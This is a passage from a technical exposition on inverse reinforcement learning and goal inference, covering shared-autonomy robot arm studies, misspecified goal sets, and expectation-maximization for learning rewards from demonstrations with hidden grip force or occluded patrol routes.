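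However, the participants did not prefer the new method. On a scale from 1 for predict-then-blend to 7 for the new method, with 4 as neutral, their average preference was 2.9. With only ten people, this preference was not statistically significant. They felt more in control with predict-then-blend, and that difference was statistically significant. One participant knew that the new method was quicker but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

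The recordings suggest that preferences split partly because people worked with the robot differently. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and only corrected its direction. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. The user model assumes that people steer as if the robot were not helping, so it fits neither group well. Someone who stops pushing forward because the robot is already moving forward gives the robot less evidence about the goal.

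In a second study, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, 2017) had 23 people use a robot arm holding a fork to spear one of three bites of food. The participants told the experimenter which bite they wanted, but the robot did not use this information. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: no help, predict-then-blend, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself. Hindsight optimization was faster than blending (p < 0.001) and succeeded slightly more often (p = 0.0498). This time people also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006).

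The task probably explains much of the reversal. The hardest part, tilting the fork downwards, came at the start and was the same for all three bites, so a robot could help with it before knowing the goal. The predict-then-blend robot gave no help 69% of the time because its confidence in the goal was too low, and that confidence took 29 seconds on average to rise high enough. By then the user had done the difficult part. Speed alone did not make a method popular, since people tended to prefer steering without any help to using the fully autonomous robot, which was the fastest. One user complained that the autonomous robot had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

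Knowing the likely goals can also help a robot keep out of the way. In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them, and the robot had to choose a box that the person was not about to use. Averaging over the person's possible goals led to less waiting and fewer near-collisions than committing to a prediction once its probability reached 50%. The results for total time were mixed, partly because a robot that commits to one box can plan a faster movement.

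### A target missing from the list

In all of these experiments, the user's target was on the robot's list. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, examined what happens when it is not. Suppose the user is reaching for a spoon that the robot doesn't know about, and that her inputs have probability $e^{-20}$ if she wants cup A and $e^{-25}$ if she wants cup B. Neither cup explains what she is doing, but the posterior probabilities have to add up to one, so cup A gets 99.3%. In their simulation of a reach towards an unlisted goal, the probability of one wrong goal quickly went to 1. A robot that shares control according to this probability would have taken over completely.

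Their remedy is to ask how well each goal explains the inputs on its own, without comparing it with the others. For each goal they estimate a confidence

$$\hat\beta_g=\frac{tk}{2\,w_g},$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps, $k$ is the number of dimensions in an action and $w_g$ is the cost wasted so far if $g$ is the goal. (They add a small constant to $w_g$ to keep the estimate from blowing up when nothing has been wasted.) The user's share of control is 1 or $1/\hat\beta_g$ for the most likely goal, whichever is smaller. After ten steps in three dimensions, a waste of 5 gives a confidence of 3, and the user has a third of the control. A waste of 60 gives 0.25, and the user has all of it.

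When confidence is low for every goal, the robot asks for a few demonstrations, learns a cost function from them by maximum-entropy IRL and adds it to the list. On a simulated arm, the user kept full control while she steered to an unknown goal, and the robot could help with that goal after learning it. A predict-then-blend robot pulled the arm towards a known goal near her path, so she had to steer against it.

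The confidence measure is less reliable when the list is long or flexible. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which applied the same idea to demonstrations and corrections, warns that a wrong hypothesis may then fit fairly well, and the remaining mismatch may look like slight noise. Low confidence can also mean either that the goal is missing or that the model of how people act is wrong, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

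### Discovering goals without a list

An earlier method built its list of goals from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used video from hat-mounted cameras that people wore in homes, offices and a laboratory. Whenever the wearer stopped walking, the system added that place to its set of goals and updated the reward weights using the trip that had just ended. It then predicted the next destination with the same formula as for the taxis.

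The system could detect the stop that ended each trip, so each update was a step on a convex problem. This let Rhinehart and Kitani prove that the average gap between their running predictions and those of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, shrinks to zero. The average probability that the system gave to the true goal ranged from 38% to 67% across the five places, compared with 10% to 23% for guessing evenly. It rose to between 67% and 88% when hand-labelled goals and actions replaced automatic detection, so much of the error came from the vision system. The method cannot predict a destination on the wearer's first visit, because the place is not yet in its set of known destinations.

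A more recent approach removes the list altogether by letting any state be a goal. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2026), Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach train a simulated agent that practises on its own, without rewards or demonstrations. It picks states that it has rarely visited as goals and learns to reach them. It then watches a single demonstration $\tau$, infers the goal and heads for it. Under the maximum-entropy model, the posterior is

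$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big).$$

The normalizing constant $Z_g$, which again sums over all possible trajectories, is large for goals that are easy to reach. Subtracting its logarithm keeps a goal from seeming likely just because almost any behaviour would earn a high reward under it. Suppose a demonstration passes through a doorway to a shelf and collects a reward of 2 if the doorway was the goal and 1 if the shelf was. Without the constant, the doorway gets 73% of the probability. Most trajectories cross the doorway, so its $\log Z_g$ might be 1.9, compared with 0.1 for the shelf. With these values subtracted, the shelf gets 69%.

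Wantlin and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the constant reverses the conclusion. An agent starts in state 1 and can either stay there or try to move to state 2. The attempt succeeds half the time, and the move is permanent. The demonstrator always tries to move, but with a discount factor of 0.5, it still spends two thirds of its discounted time in state 1. A method that infers reward from time spent would infer a higher reward for state 1 and imitate the demonstrator by staying there. They prove that an earlier method, the forward-backward representation, makes this mistake.

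On a road map, the learner can calculate the normalizing constant $Z_g$, but with continuous movement and any state as a possible goal, it would need a separate, very difficult integral for each goal. Wantlin and colleagues avoid this by learning the posterior directly. During practice the agent knows which goal it was pursuing, so they train a neural network to predict the goal from the trajectory. If attempts at many different goals pass through the doorway, the network learns that passing through it is weak evidence about the goal. The practice trajectories already reflect how easy each goal is to reach, so the learner doesn't have to calculate $Z_g$.

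The method imitated other trained agents better than the forward-backward representation did on three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm, pushing an object and walking on four legs. The learned posterior could be less accurate with a human demonstrator, because it is correct only if the demonstrator acts much as the practising agent would with the same goal. That assumption fails when the demonstrator can see something that was absent from the agent's practice.

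### Steering round something the robot cannot see

In the two-cup example, a user who wants the right cup might first steer left to avoid a thin glass that the robot's camera has missed. The robot's map shows open space there. After three units straight towards the left cup, she has wasted 2.6 units of travel if her goal is the right cup and none if it is the left, so the robot gives the left cup a 93% probability. Once she clears the glass and turns right, she has to travel a little over two units towards the right cup before the probabilities are equal again, even if the robot has not been pulling the other way. Her steering looks like a change of mind, although her goal stayed the same.

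Javdani and colleagues suggest adding collision avoidance to the cost function, which would help with obstacles that the robot has detected. The confidence measure doesn't prevent the initial mistake, because the first three units of the path fit the left cup perfectly. The measure falls only after the user turns, when the whole path fits neither cup. The robot might then ask for demonstrations and mistakenly learn a new task that includes the detour. The robot could also treat the glass as a second hidden variable, as the taxi learner could with a road closure. If it assigns a 5% probability to an obstacle that makes her detour the best route to the right cup, the probability of the left cup falls only from 93% to 89%.

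Models of imperfect planning seem like a natural solution, since they are meant for people who take detours and turn back. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe one called sequential inverse plan search in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It assumes that a person plans for a limited time, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again from wherever they end up. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, the observer extends the plans, drops those that don't fit the person's actions, and concentrates on the rest.

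In one test of sequential inverse plan search, an agent in a maze wanted a blue gem but picked up only one of the two keys it needed, so it had to go back. The usual softmax model treats mistakes as random errors in single actions. After the agent turned back, the softmax model still rated a yellow gem as more likely, because it assigns a fair probability to undoing earlier moves. Sequential inverse plan search switched to the blue gem. Over ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model.

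This should help with the glass once the user turns round, since turning back would count more strongly against the left cup. It helps less before that, because the simulated planner searches the robot's map, where even a short search would find a clear way to the right cup. A detour through open space is therefore still much better evidence for the left cup than for poor planning. Even if the robot settles on the right cup, it has misunderstood the detour, which the user planned well using better information.

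People can make the same kind of error. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked 100 participants to guess which English word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. In some rounds, the first few moves suggested a plausible word but only cleared blocks out of the way. Participants tended to keep their early guesses after later moves had made them unlikely. A version of the planning model that generates a few likely words and then discards those that don't fit made similar errors, and it matched people's guesses better than an exact calculation over all possible words. Participants could in principle work out why each move was necessary because they could see every block, but the robot cannot do this with a glass that is missing from its map.

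Even a robot that knew the user wanted the right cup would pull the hand straight towards it, and into the glass. The feeding study had a milder version of this problem. The camera sometimes misjudged where a bite of food was. Users could see the error and tried to correct it, but the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such disagreements and reduce its help.

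## Sorting balls when grip force was not recorded

In the taxi and robot arm examples, the learner saw every movement and had to work out the goal. Here, the learner can't see part of the movement itself. *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) is about getting a robot to learn to sort fruit by watching a person. Cameras show which fruit goes into which bin, but not how hard the hand squeezes, and a robot that grips ripe fruit firmly will damage it.

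The experiment used coloured balls in place of the fruit, six of each of four types: hard black, soft red, hard white and soft green. The hard balls were ping-pong balls and the soft ones were clay. Black and red balls went into bin 1, and white and green balls went into bin 2. A motion-capture system tracked markers on the person's arm and wrist, and a video camera recorded the session. From these recordings, a robot arm had to learn where each ball goes and which balls to handle gently.

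### The visible and the hidden part

The person's MDP has 384 states. Each state combines the ball's position (on the table, in the centre, in bin 1 or in bin 2), its type, whether the hand is holding it, and how long the previous action took, in 12 intervals from under 0.3 seconds to over 1.3 seconds. There are seven actions: grab firmly, grab gently, move to the centre, move to bin 1, move to bin 2, release firmly and release gently. The reward has 12 weights, three for each type of ball: releasing it in bin 1, releasing it in bin 2 and handling it gently.

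A full trajectory is $X=(Y,Z)$. The visible part $Y$ contains the positions, ball types and times, and the hidden part $Z$ contains the choice between gentle and firm at each grab and release.

If the learner ignored $Z$ and matched only the features it can see, the weights on the four features for gentle handling would stay at zero, because those features depend on hidden actions. Without a reward for gentleness, the robot would always grip firmly, because its own gripper drops 17% of balls when it holds them gently and 11% when it holds them firmly.

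### A constraint that depends on the model

When part of the data is missing, the average features that maximum-entropy IRL has to match are incomplete. The learner can fill them in with their expected values given the visible part. The constraint becomes

$$\sum_X P(X)\,f(X)=\sum_Y\tilde P(Y)\sum_Z P(Z\mid Y)\,f(Y,Z),\qquad P(Z\mid Y)=\frac{P(Y,Z)}{\sum_{Z'}P(Y,Z')}.$$

Here $f(X)$ is the vector of feature totals and $\tilde P(Y)$ is the share of recorded trajectories whose visible part is $Y$. With complete data, the right-hand side is a fixed list of numbers, so the constraint is linear in $P$ and the average of any two distributions that satisfy it also satisfies it. When grip force is missing, the right-hand side contains $P$ inside a fraction, and the average of two such distributions may not satisfy the constraint.

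A small example shows how. Suppose that trips from a junction go straight, left or right, with rewards of 0, $w$ and $-w$. The single feature is 0 for straight, 1 for left and −1 for right. The learner sees only whether a trip went straight, and 90% of trips did not. Writing $S$, $L$ and $R$ for the model's probabilities, the constraint is

$$L-R=0.9\,\frac{L-R}{L+R}.$$

The constraint holds if $L=R$ or if $L+R=0.9$, so the permitted distributions form two crossing lines. The distribution that gives each direction a third is on the first line, and the one with 90% left and 10% straight is on the second. Their average is on neither line, so the problem is no longer convex, even though the entropy that the learner maximizes is still concave.

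The general approach comes from Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, who developed it for statistical models with hidden variables, such as the unrecorded grammar of a sentence. Bogert and colleagues applied it to behaviour. The principle is to maximize the entropy of the complete distribution subject to the constraint above. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(X)$ to zero, as in the derivation for complete data, gives

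$$-\log P(X)-1+\theta^\top f(X)+\mu+\frac{\tilde P(Y)}{P(Y)}\,\theta^\top\Big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid Y]-f(X)\Big)=0.$$

Everything but the last term is familiar. The last term compares the reward of this particular completion of $Y$ with the average reward of all its completions, and it makes the equation impossible to solve in closed form. Wang and colleagues drop it. What remains is the log-linear distribution from before,

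$$P(X)\approx\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(X)\big)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is again the normalizing constant and has nothing to do with the hidden part $Z$.

The dropped term is zero when all completions of $Y$ have the same reward, so the approximation is exact only if the hidden part doesn't matter to the demonstrator, which seems a poor basis for learning about grip. However, a learner can also adopt the log-linear form as an assumption if they believe that the demonstrator favours trajectories in proportion to the exponential of their reward, which is how IRL interprets the form. The form also rules out solutions that don't fit the observations. Without this restriction, the principle would assign a probability of one third to each direction in the junction example, because that distribution satisfies the constraint and has the highest entropy, even though 90% of trips did not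 go straight.

### Expectation-maximization for the hidden grip

Even with the log-linear form, the expected features still depend on $\theta$, so Bogert and colleagues use EM. The E-step uses the current weights $\theta_k$ to compute the expected features

$$\hat f_k=\sum_Y\tilde P(Y)\sum_Z P(Z\mid Y,\theta_k)\,f(Y,Z),$$

and the M-step fits new weights $\theta_{k+1}$ to them as if they were data. The learner stops when the weights no longer change, because the model then reproduces the features that it was itself used to fill in.

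At the junction, 90% of trips turned, and the E-step uses the current $w$ to estimate what share of them went left and what share went right. This gives an expected feature of $0.9\tanh w$. The M-step then finds the weight at which the whole model has this expected feature. Starting from 0.5, $w$ goes to 0.67, 0.89 and 1.16, and converges to 2.18, while starting from −0.5 it converges to −2.18. Starting from 0, it stays at 0, because the E-step splits the turns evenly and the M-step then returns a weight of 0 again.

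The log-likelihood of the visible data explains this:

$$\ell(w)=0.9\log\big(e^{w}+e^{-w}\big)-\log\big(1+e^{w}+e^{-w}\big).$$

If the learner could see the turns, the first term would be a straight line in $w$ and the whole function would be concave. Summing over left and right replaces the line with a convex curve, so there can be several peaks, as with the unfinished taxi trips. At $w=0$ the second derivative is $0.9-\tfrac23\approx0.23$, which is positive, so this point is the bottom of a valley. These are the three values of $w$ at which the log-linear model satisfies the constraint:

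| $w$ | Left | Straight | Right | Log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 88.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% | −0.325 | 0.386 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −0.475 | 1.099 |
| −2.18 | 1.1% | 10.0% | 88.9% | −0.325 | 0.386 |

Both outer solutions reproduce the visible data perfectly, but they imply opposite preferences. A few trips on which the learner saw the turn would help it choose between them, but more trips of the same kind would not.

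Ziebart and colleagues had mentioned EM in a footnote to their 2008 paper, for a different kind of missing information. When outcomes are random, the average features of a few demonstrations depend partly on luck. They suggested fitting the model to these averages, running the resulting policy in the MDP to estimate the averages better, and fitting again. They noted that the log-likelihood is "incomplete (and non-convex)" but had no space to work out the details.

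### Likelihood, entropy and restarts

Bogert and colleagues state a theorem to justify using EM. According to the theorem, if the distribution over complete trajectories is log-linear, then the reward that maximizes the likelihood of the visible data also maximizes the entropy subject to the model-dependent constraint.

Taken literally, this is too strong. In the junction example, the likelihood is highest at $w=\pm2.18$, but $w=0$ satisfies the same constraint with almost three times the entropy. The version that Wang and colleagues prove is more careful. Maximizing the likelihood of a log-linear model leads to a solution that satisfies the constraint, but when there are several such solutions, likelihood and entropy can rank them differently. The two quantities are related by

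$$\ell(\theta)=-H(P_\theta)+H_\theta(Z\mid Y)$$

at any solution, where $H(P_\theta)$ is the entropy of the complete distribution and $H_\theta(Z\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the hidden part once the visible part is known. With complete data the second term is zero and there is only one fitted distribution, so the conflict disappears. Their proof also covers every point where the slope of the likelihood is zero, including the bottom of a valley, although the theorem mentions only local maxima.

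Bogert and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues in running EM from random starts and keeping the solution with the highest entropy. In the junction example, this rule would pick $w=0$ if EM ever returned it. A random start will almost never be exactly zero, and EM moves away from zero from anywhere else. But if all the weights start at zero, which is a natural default, EM stays there. The entropy rule would then prefer $w=0$ to the good solutions, even though it fits the data worse than any nearby weights, so it seems sensible to check the likelihood too.

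Some evidence supports preferring high entropy. Wang and colleagues generated data from mixtures of several bell-shaped distributions, hid which one each data point came from, and ran EM from 300 random starts. With small samples, the solution with the highest entropy was closer to the true distribution than the one with the highest likelihood. This advantage persisted with large samples in two of the four settings, but in the other two, maximum likelihood became slightly better after about 500 or 1,000 data points. They also grouped measurements of iris flowers without using the species labels, and the entropy rule put 12% of the flowers in the wrong group, compared with 24% for maximum likelihood. In *Boltzmann Machine Learning with the Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2012) report a similar small-sample advantage for a type of neural network. None of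 these data are records of behaviour, but the small-sample results may still be relevant because a single session of ball sorting is a small sample.

Bogert and Kothe later proposed a principle meant to make such choices unnecessary, in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023). Among the log-linear models that exactly reproduce the frequencies of the visible data, they choose the one with the highest entropy. They state that this problem is convex and has a unique solution. The junction is a counterexample. Requiring 10% of trips to go straight rules out $w=0$ but leaves 2.18 and −2.18, which have equal entropy. The proof assumes that the log-linear models form a convex set. They don't here, since the average of the two solutions has 45% of trips going left, 45% going right and 10% going straight, and no value of $w$ gives those proportions. The difficulty doesn't arise in Bogert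 and Kothe's own illustration, where the single feature is either 0 or 1 and the log-linear models happen to form a straight line.

### Following a fugitive under trees

Bogert and colleagues first tested their method in a simulation, where they knew the true reward and could measure the inverse learning error. A drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 3 by 4 sectors, some of them covered by forest. The fugitive can move in four directions, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The reward has three features: one deducts reward for every move, and the other two apply when the fugitive reaches a safe sector or a penalty sector. The learner received up to 50 trajectories of five steps each. Bogert and colleagues started EM from 10 sets of random weights and averaged the results over 100 runs.

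They compared EM with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that ignores the hidden parts and with IRL*, an earlier method by Bogert and Doshi. IRL* matches features over the visible states only and searches for the weights without using the gradient.

When the drone could see everything, EM and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gave identical results, as they should when no data were missing. IRL* did slightly better. In his dissertation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, Bogert (2016) attributes this to the short trajectories. Some ended before the fugitive reached a goal, which affected the methods that work with whole trajectories more than IRL*, which works with policies.

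Next, forest covered the last column of the grid, which contained both the safe sector and the penalty sector. The method that ignored hidden parts had no observations of the fugitive reaching either sector, and its error stayed well above zero however many trajectories it received. The errors of EM and IRL* fell to zero, and the difference between EM and the method that ignored hidden parts was statistically significant (p < 0.001). EM could succeed because the visible steps still showed where the fugitive entered the trees, and the fugitive's possible moves from there were known.

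In the hardest version, the forest covered different sectors on each trajectory. The two alternatives require the hidden sectors to stay the same, so only EM could run. Its error fell as the number of trajectories grew.

These trajectories were short because the E-step sums over every possible way of filling the gap, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With three hidden sectors and four actions, there are 12 possibilities per step, or about 249,000 for a gap of five steps, before the learner discards those that the dynamics rule out. Later variants sample from the possibilities instead of summing over all of them. The sum is much easier for the ball-sorting problem, since the only unknowns are whether each grab and release was gentle.

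### Twenty-four balls

In the second experiment, each method learned a reward from a single session in which one person sorted 24 balls. A small robot arm then used that reward to sort 24 balls. A control learned from the same session but was also given the grip force.

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grips ignored | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| IRL* | 21 | 3 | 5 |
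| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grips revealed | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM converged in four rounds and did as well as the control. All the methods learned which bin each ball belonged in, so their results differed because of grip. The method that ignored hidden grips led the robot to hold everything firmly, which damaged nearly all of the 12 soft balls. IRL* led the robot to hold every type gently except the soft green one. The firm grip on soft green balls explains the five it damaged, and the gentle grip, which is less secure, explains its extra drops.

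The test provides less evidence than 24 independent trials would. The robot follows a fixed policy, so it treats all balls of one type alike, and the five damaged balls probably reflect a single wrong decision about green clay. The comparison therefore covers only four decisions about grip, all from one demonstration. EM got all four right, and IRL* got three wrong. Repeating the experiment with other people's sessions would show how often EM gets all four right.

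### Why timing gave the grip away

EM could infer the grip because people handle soft balls more slowly. The difference is small, and Bogert reports that the times for gentle and firm handling overlap considerably, so the time of a single grab isn't enough to identify the grip. However, all six balls of a type share one weight for gentleness, so the learner can combine weak evidence across them.

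Suppose that 70% of gentle grabs are slow, compared with 30% of firm ones, and that the person grabbed the red balls slowly four times out of six. Labelling each grab with the more likely grip would make four of the six gentle, or 67%. This is too low, because some gentle grabs are fast. If EM starts with a 50% probability that a red ball gets a gentle grab, the estimate rises to 57% after the first round and 62% after the second, and eventually converges to 92%. At that value, the model predicts that two thirds of red-ball grabs are slow, as observed.

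An estimate from six balls can be fragile. In the same example, if three of the grabs had been slow instead of four, the estimate would be 50%. If gentle and firm grabs took equally long, the E-step would return whatever probability it started with, and the learned preference would depend entirely on the random starting weights.

The learner also had to know how long each kind of grab usually takes. According to the appendix to Bogert's dissertation, he built the distribution of times for each action from the recorded trajectories, assuming that the true actions were known. The learner did not receive the grip for any particular ball, but its timing model came from data with labelled grips. This weakens the claim that the robot learned gentleness without information about force. A fruit-packing company would need some recordings with known grips, or another source for the timings, before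 it could use EM on recordings with unknown grips.

### The same actions from a different reward

These are the weights that each method learned for handling the four types of ball gently:

| Method | Hard black | Soft red | Hard white | Soft green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grips ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IRL* | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.61 | −0.78 |
| EM | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.0109 |
| Grips revealed | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4991 |

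EM's weights indicate that gentleness matters for soft balls and not for hard ones. But the control gives the two soft types nearly the same weight, while EM gives green clay about a thirtieth of the weight it gives red. The weights in each of these two rows, together with those for the bins, add up to about 1, so scale alone does not explain the difference.

EM's small weight for handling green clay gently, 0.0109, was only just enough to make the robot choose the gentle grip. Its weight for putting a green ball in the correct bin is 0.1647. If the robot earns the bin weight only when the ball arrives, earns the gentleness weight as soon as it chooses the gentle grip, and does not discount, a firm grip is worth $0.89\times0.1647\approx0.1466$ and a gentle grip is worth $0.83\times0.1647+0.0109\approx0.1476$. If the gentle grip had dropped 18% of balls instead of 17%, the robot would have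 chosen the firm grip and squashed the green clay. With the control's weights, it would have chosen the gentle grip at any drop rate, because those weights give almost no value to getting the ball into the bin.

So EM reproduced the right behaviour on this arm, but its reward might fail on a machine with a different body, where a learned reward should be more useful than copied actions. The control's reward may not be the person's true reward either. Under that reward, a robot would hold green clay gently even if it dropped nearly every ball, which the person presumably would not want.

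The experimenters also helped the learner by marking the type of ball in each recorded trajectory, which let it connect slow handling with red and green balls. If the soft and hard balls had looked identical and the person had told them apart by touch, the learner would have seen what looked like the same kind of ball handled sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly, for no visible reason. It would have fitted one weight for gentleness to both, and the robot would have held them all in the same way. Revealing the grips would not have solved this problem, because the learner would still have lacked what the person knew about each ball.

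## Patrolling robots that are out of sight for part of their route

A robot that drives round a corner may stay out of sight for a minute or more, and it could be doing an enormous number of things there. The learner had far fewer possibilities to consider in the ball example, where each grip was either gentle or firm. Prashant Doshi's group at the University of Georgia has studied this problem since 2014 using a patrol task. Two small robots drive up and down hallways and turn round at the ends. A third robot, the learner, watches from a corner and can see only part of the route. It has to infer the patrollers' reward, predict where they will be, and reach a goal without being seen.

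In *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, Bogert and Doshi (2017) gave the learner at most six minutes (180 two-second time steps) to watch. The whole attempt had to finish within 25 minutes, so a slow method could fail even if it would eventually find the right reward. The patrollers' true reward favours moving and turning round at the ends of the hallways. The learner may never see a patroller turn, although the turning points determine when the patroller will come back.

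The quickest approach, IRL*, drops the hidden states. The gradient is then zero for any feature that is active only out of sight, such as turning at the far end. The learner can still get some information about that feature's weight, because a robot rewarded for turning at the far end drives straight past the learner to get there. But the learner has to find the weight by trial and error, and the method's accuracy varied widely from run to run when little of the route was visible.

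### Why long gaps are expensive

EM fills in the hidden steps instead. For $N$ robots that are out of sight for $T'$ steps, each with $|S_{\text{hid}}|$ possible hidden states and $|A|$ actions, the number of ways to do this is of the order of

$$\big(|S_{\text{hid}}|\,|A|\big)^{N T'}.$$

A later version of the patrol map has 124 states per robot. If 87 of them are hidden and there are four actions, one robot has 348 possibilities at each step, compared with 12 for the fugitive under the trees. A gap of five steps, or ten seconds, gives about $5\times10^{12}$ combinations for one robot and $2.6\times10^{25}$ for two. Even after the impossible combinations are excluded, far too many remain to list.

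The learner doesn't have to list whole paths, because where a patroller goes next depends only on its current state and action. All paths that reach the same state at the same time can therefore share the rest of the calculation. The forward-backward algorithm uses this to pass probabilities forward from the last sighting and backward from the next one. Bogert and Doshi say the computation it needs is proportional to $T'(|S_{\text{hid}}||A|)^N$, which grows linearly with the length of the gap.

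The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of robots. When two patrollers meet in a narrow hallway, one stops and the other drives slowly round it, so a delay in one robot's hidden path may depend on where the other robot was. The learner therefore has to calculate over their positions together and repeat the calculation in every round of EM.

Gibbs sampling replaces the full calculation with random samples. The learner starts with any possible completion of the gap and then redraws one piece at a time, keeping everything else fixed. For a single robot, it redraws the state and action at time $t$ with probability

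$$P(s_t,a_t\mid\text{rest})\propto T(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The terms are the probabilities of arriving in $s_t$, of choosing $a_t$ there, and of moving to the next state in the current sample. Each draw chooses among 348 possibilities, so it takes little compute however long the gap is. After many draws, the average feature totals of the sampled paths approximate the E-step.

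The sampler can get stuck when, for example, a patroller could have taken either of two parallel corridors between sightings. The sampler changes the path one step at a time, and it cannot switch corridors this way because changing a single step would make the path jump through a wall. Bogert and Doshi restart the sampler several times and average the results, but they warn that the sampler may still not converge to the right distribution.

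Redrawing several steps together would help with this, but each draw would take much longer. In simulations with 230 runs per setting, redrawing one robot's state and action together at each step was the best compromise. It gave the most accurate predictions when little was visible and the best overall success rate. Redrawing three steps at a time, or both robots together, often ran out of time. Tests with physical robots gave similar results, with better success than in simulation after six minutes of watching.

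### Updating the reward as the patrol continues

Sampling makes each E-step cheaper, but the learner still starts again whenever it wants to include new sightings. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, avoid this by keeping only the current weights, the number of trajectories so far and their average features. When $n_i$ new trajectories arrive, the learner fills in their gaps and updates the average:

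$$\hat f_{1:i}=\frac{n_{1:i-1}\,\hat f_{1:i-1}+n_i\,\hat f_i}{n_{1:i-1}+n_i}.$$

If a feature averages 0.4 over nine trajectories and is 0.9 in the tenth, the new average is 0.45. The learner then refits the weights, starting from the old ones. It never revises its estimates for the unseen parts of earlier trajectories, which it made using worse weights, but those estimates have less influence as more data arrive.

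Arora and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations increases with each update, as long as each new batch is much smaller than the data already collected. As with ordinary EM, the method can still converge to a local maximum.

They also bound how far the log-likelihood of the learned weights $\theta_i$ can fall below that of the true weights $\theta_E$:

$$\ell(\theta_E)-\ell(\theta_i)\le\frac{4K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2}.$$

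Here $K$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon_1$ is the error allowed from having only $n$ trajectories, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the error allowed from filling gaps with only $m$ samples. The bound holds with probability at least $1-2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon_1^2}-2Ke^{-2m\varepsilon_2^2}$. In the patrol task, with $K=6$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_1=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.05$, the learner needs 239 trajectories and 957 samples for 80% confidence.

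With these settings the bound is 180, which is very loose. The test trajectories had five steps with four possible actions each, so a learner that assumed completely random actions would fall at most $5\log4\approx6.9$ short per trajectory. If the bound applies to the average trajectory, as its derivation from average features suggests, it gives almost no information about the quality of the learned reward.

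In simulations, the incremental method was about as accurate as ordinary EM and up to four times as fast. With the whole route visible, robots using it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs, while those using ordinary EM never exceeded 40%. When only 30% of the route was visible, more than half of the ordinary EM runs timed out. Starting each update from random weights slowed learning, so reusing the old weights explains at least part of the gain.

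### Summing over the gap directly

For some problems, the learner can calculate the probability of a gap exactly without sampling. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, do this for taxi trips in which the GPS signal drops out. Suppose the learner sees the taxi at $u$ and next sees it at $v$. For every state $s$, let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of reaching $s$ from $u$. Then $\rho(u)=1$, and for the other states

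$$\rho(s)=\sum_{s'}\sum_a T(s\mid s',a)\,\pi(a\mid s')\,\rho(s').$$

This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them together yields $\rho(v)$, the probability of the gap. For example, a driver leaves $u$ for $B$ with probability 0.7 or $C$ with probability 0.3. From $B$ she goes to $v$ half the time, and from $C$ she always goes to $v$. The equations give $\rho(B)=0.7$, $\rho(C)=0.3$ and $\rho(v)=0.5\times0.7+0.3=0.65$. On a large network, the same equations cover every possible path, and one system of equations can handle all the gaps in trips to the same destination.

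Mai and colleagues tested this on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, from which they removed stretches at random. When they removed less than 40% of the links, the methods performed about equally well. With longer gaps, the exact method was best, and EM did worse than ignoring the gaps. However, instead of using Gibbs sampling, their version of EM listed only paths of up to five or eight links and skipped any gap too long for these. The result therefore shows the danger of a poor E-step rather than a weakness of EM in general. Summing exactly still leaves the separate peaks in the likelihood.

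The linear equations are less suitable for patrollers, who go back and forth all day, than for taxi drivers, who seldom revisit a road on the same trip. The equations compute the expected number of visits to each state, which equals the probability of reaching it only if the path cannot return there. If a robot enters $B$ and has a 50% chance of returning after each visit, the equations give $\rho(B)=2$.

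The equations also don't account for how long the gap lasted, because they add up paths of every length. A patroller that disappears down a hallway and returns 20 seconds later has had ten time steps, enough for four moves out, two quarter turns and four moves back. The length of the gap is therefore good evidence about where it turned. The sampling methods use this evidence because they fill in a fixed number of steps.

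In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi also keep track of the time steps. They climb the marginal likelihood directly instead of alternating between the two steps of EM, and they add a prior $P(\theta)$ over the reward weights:

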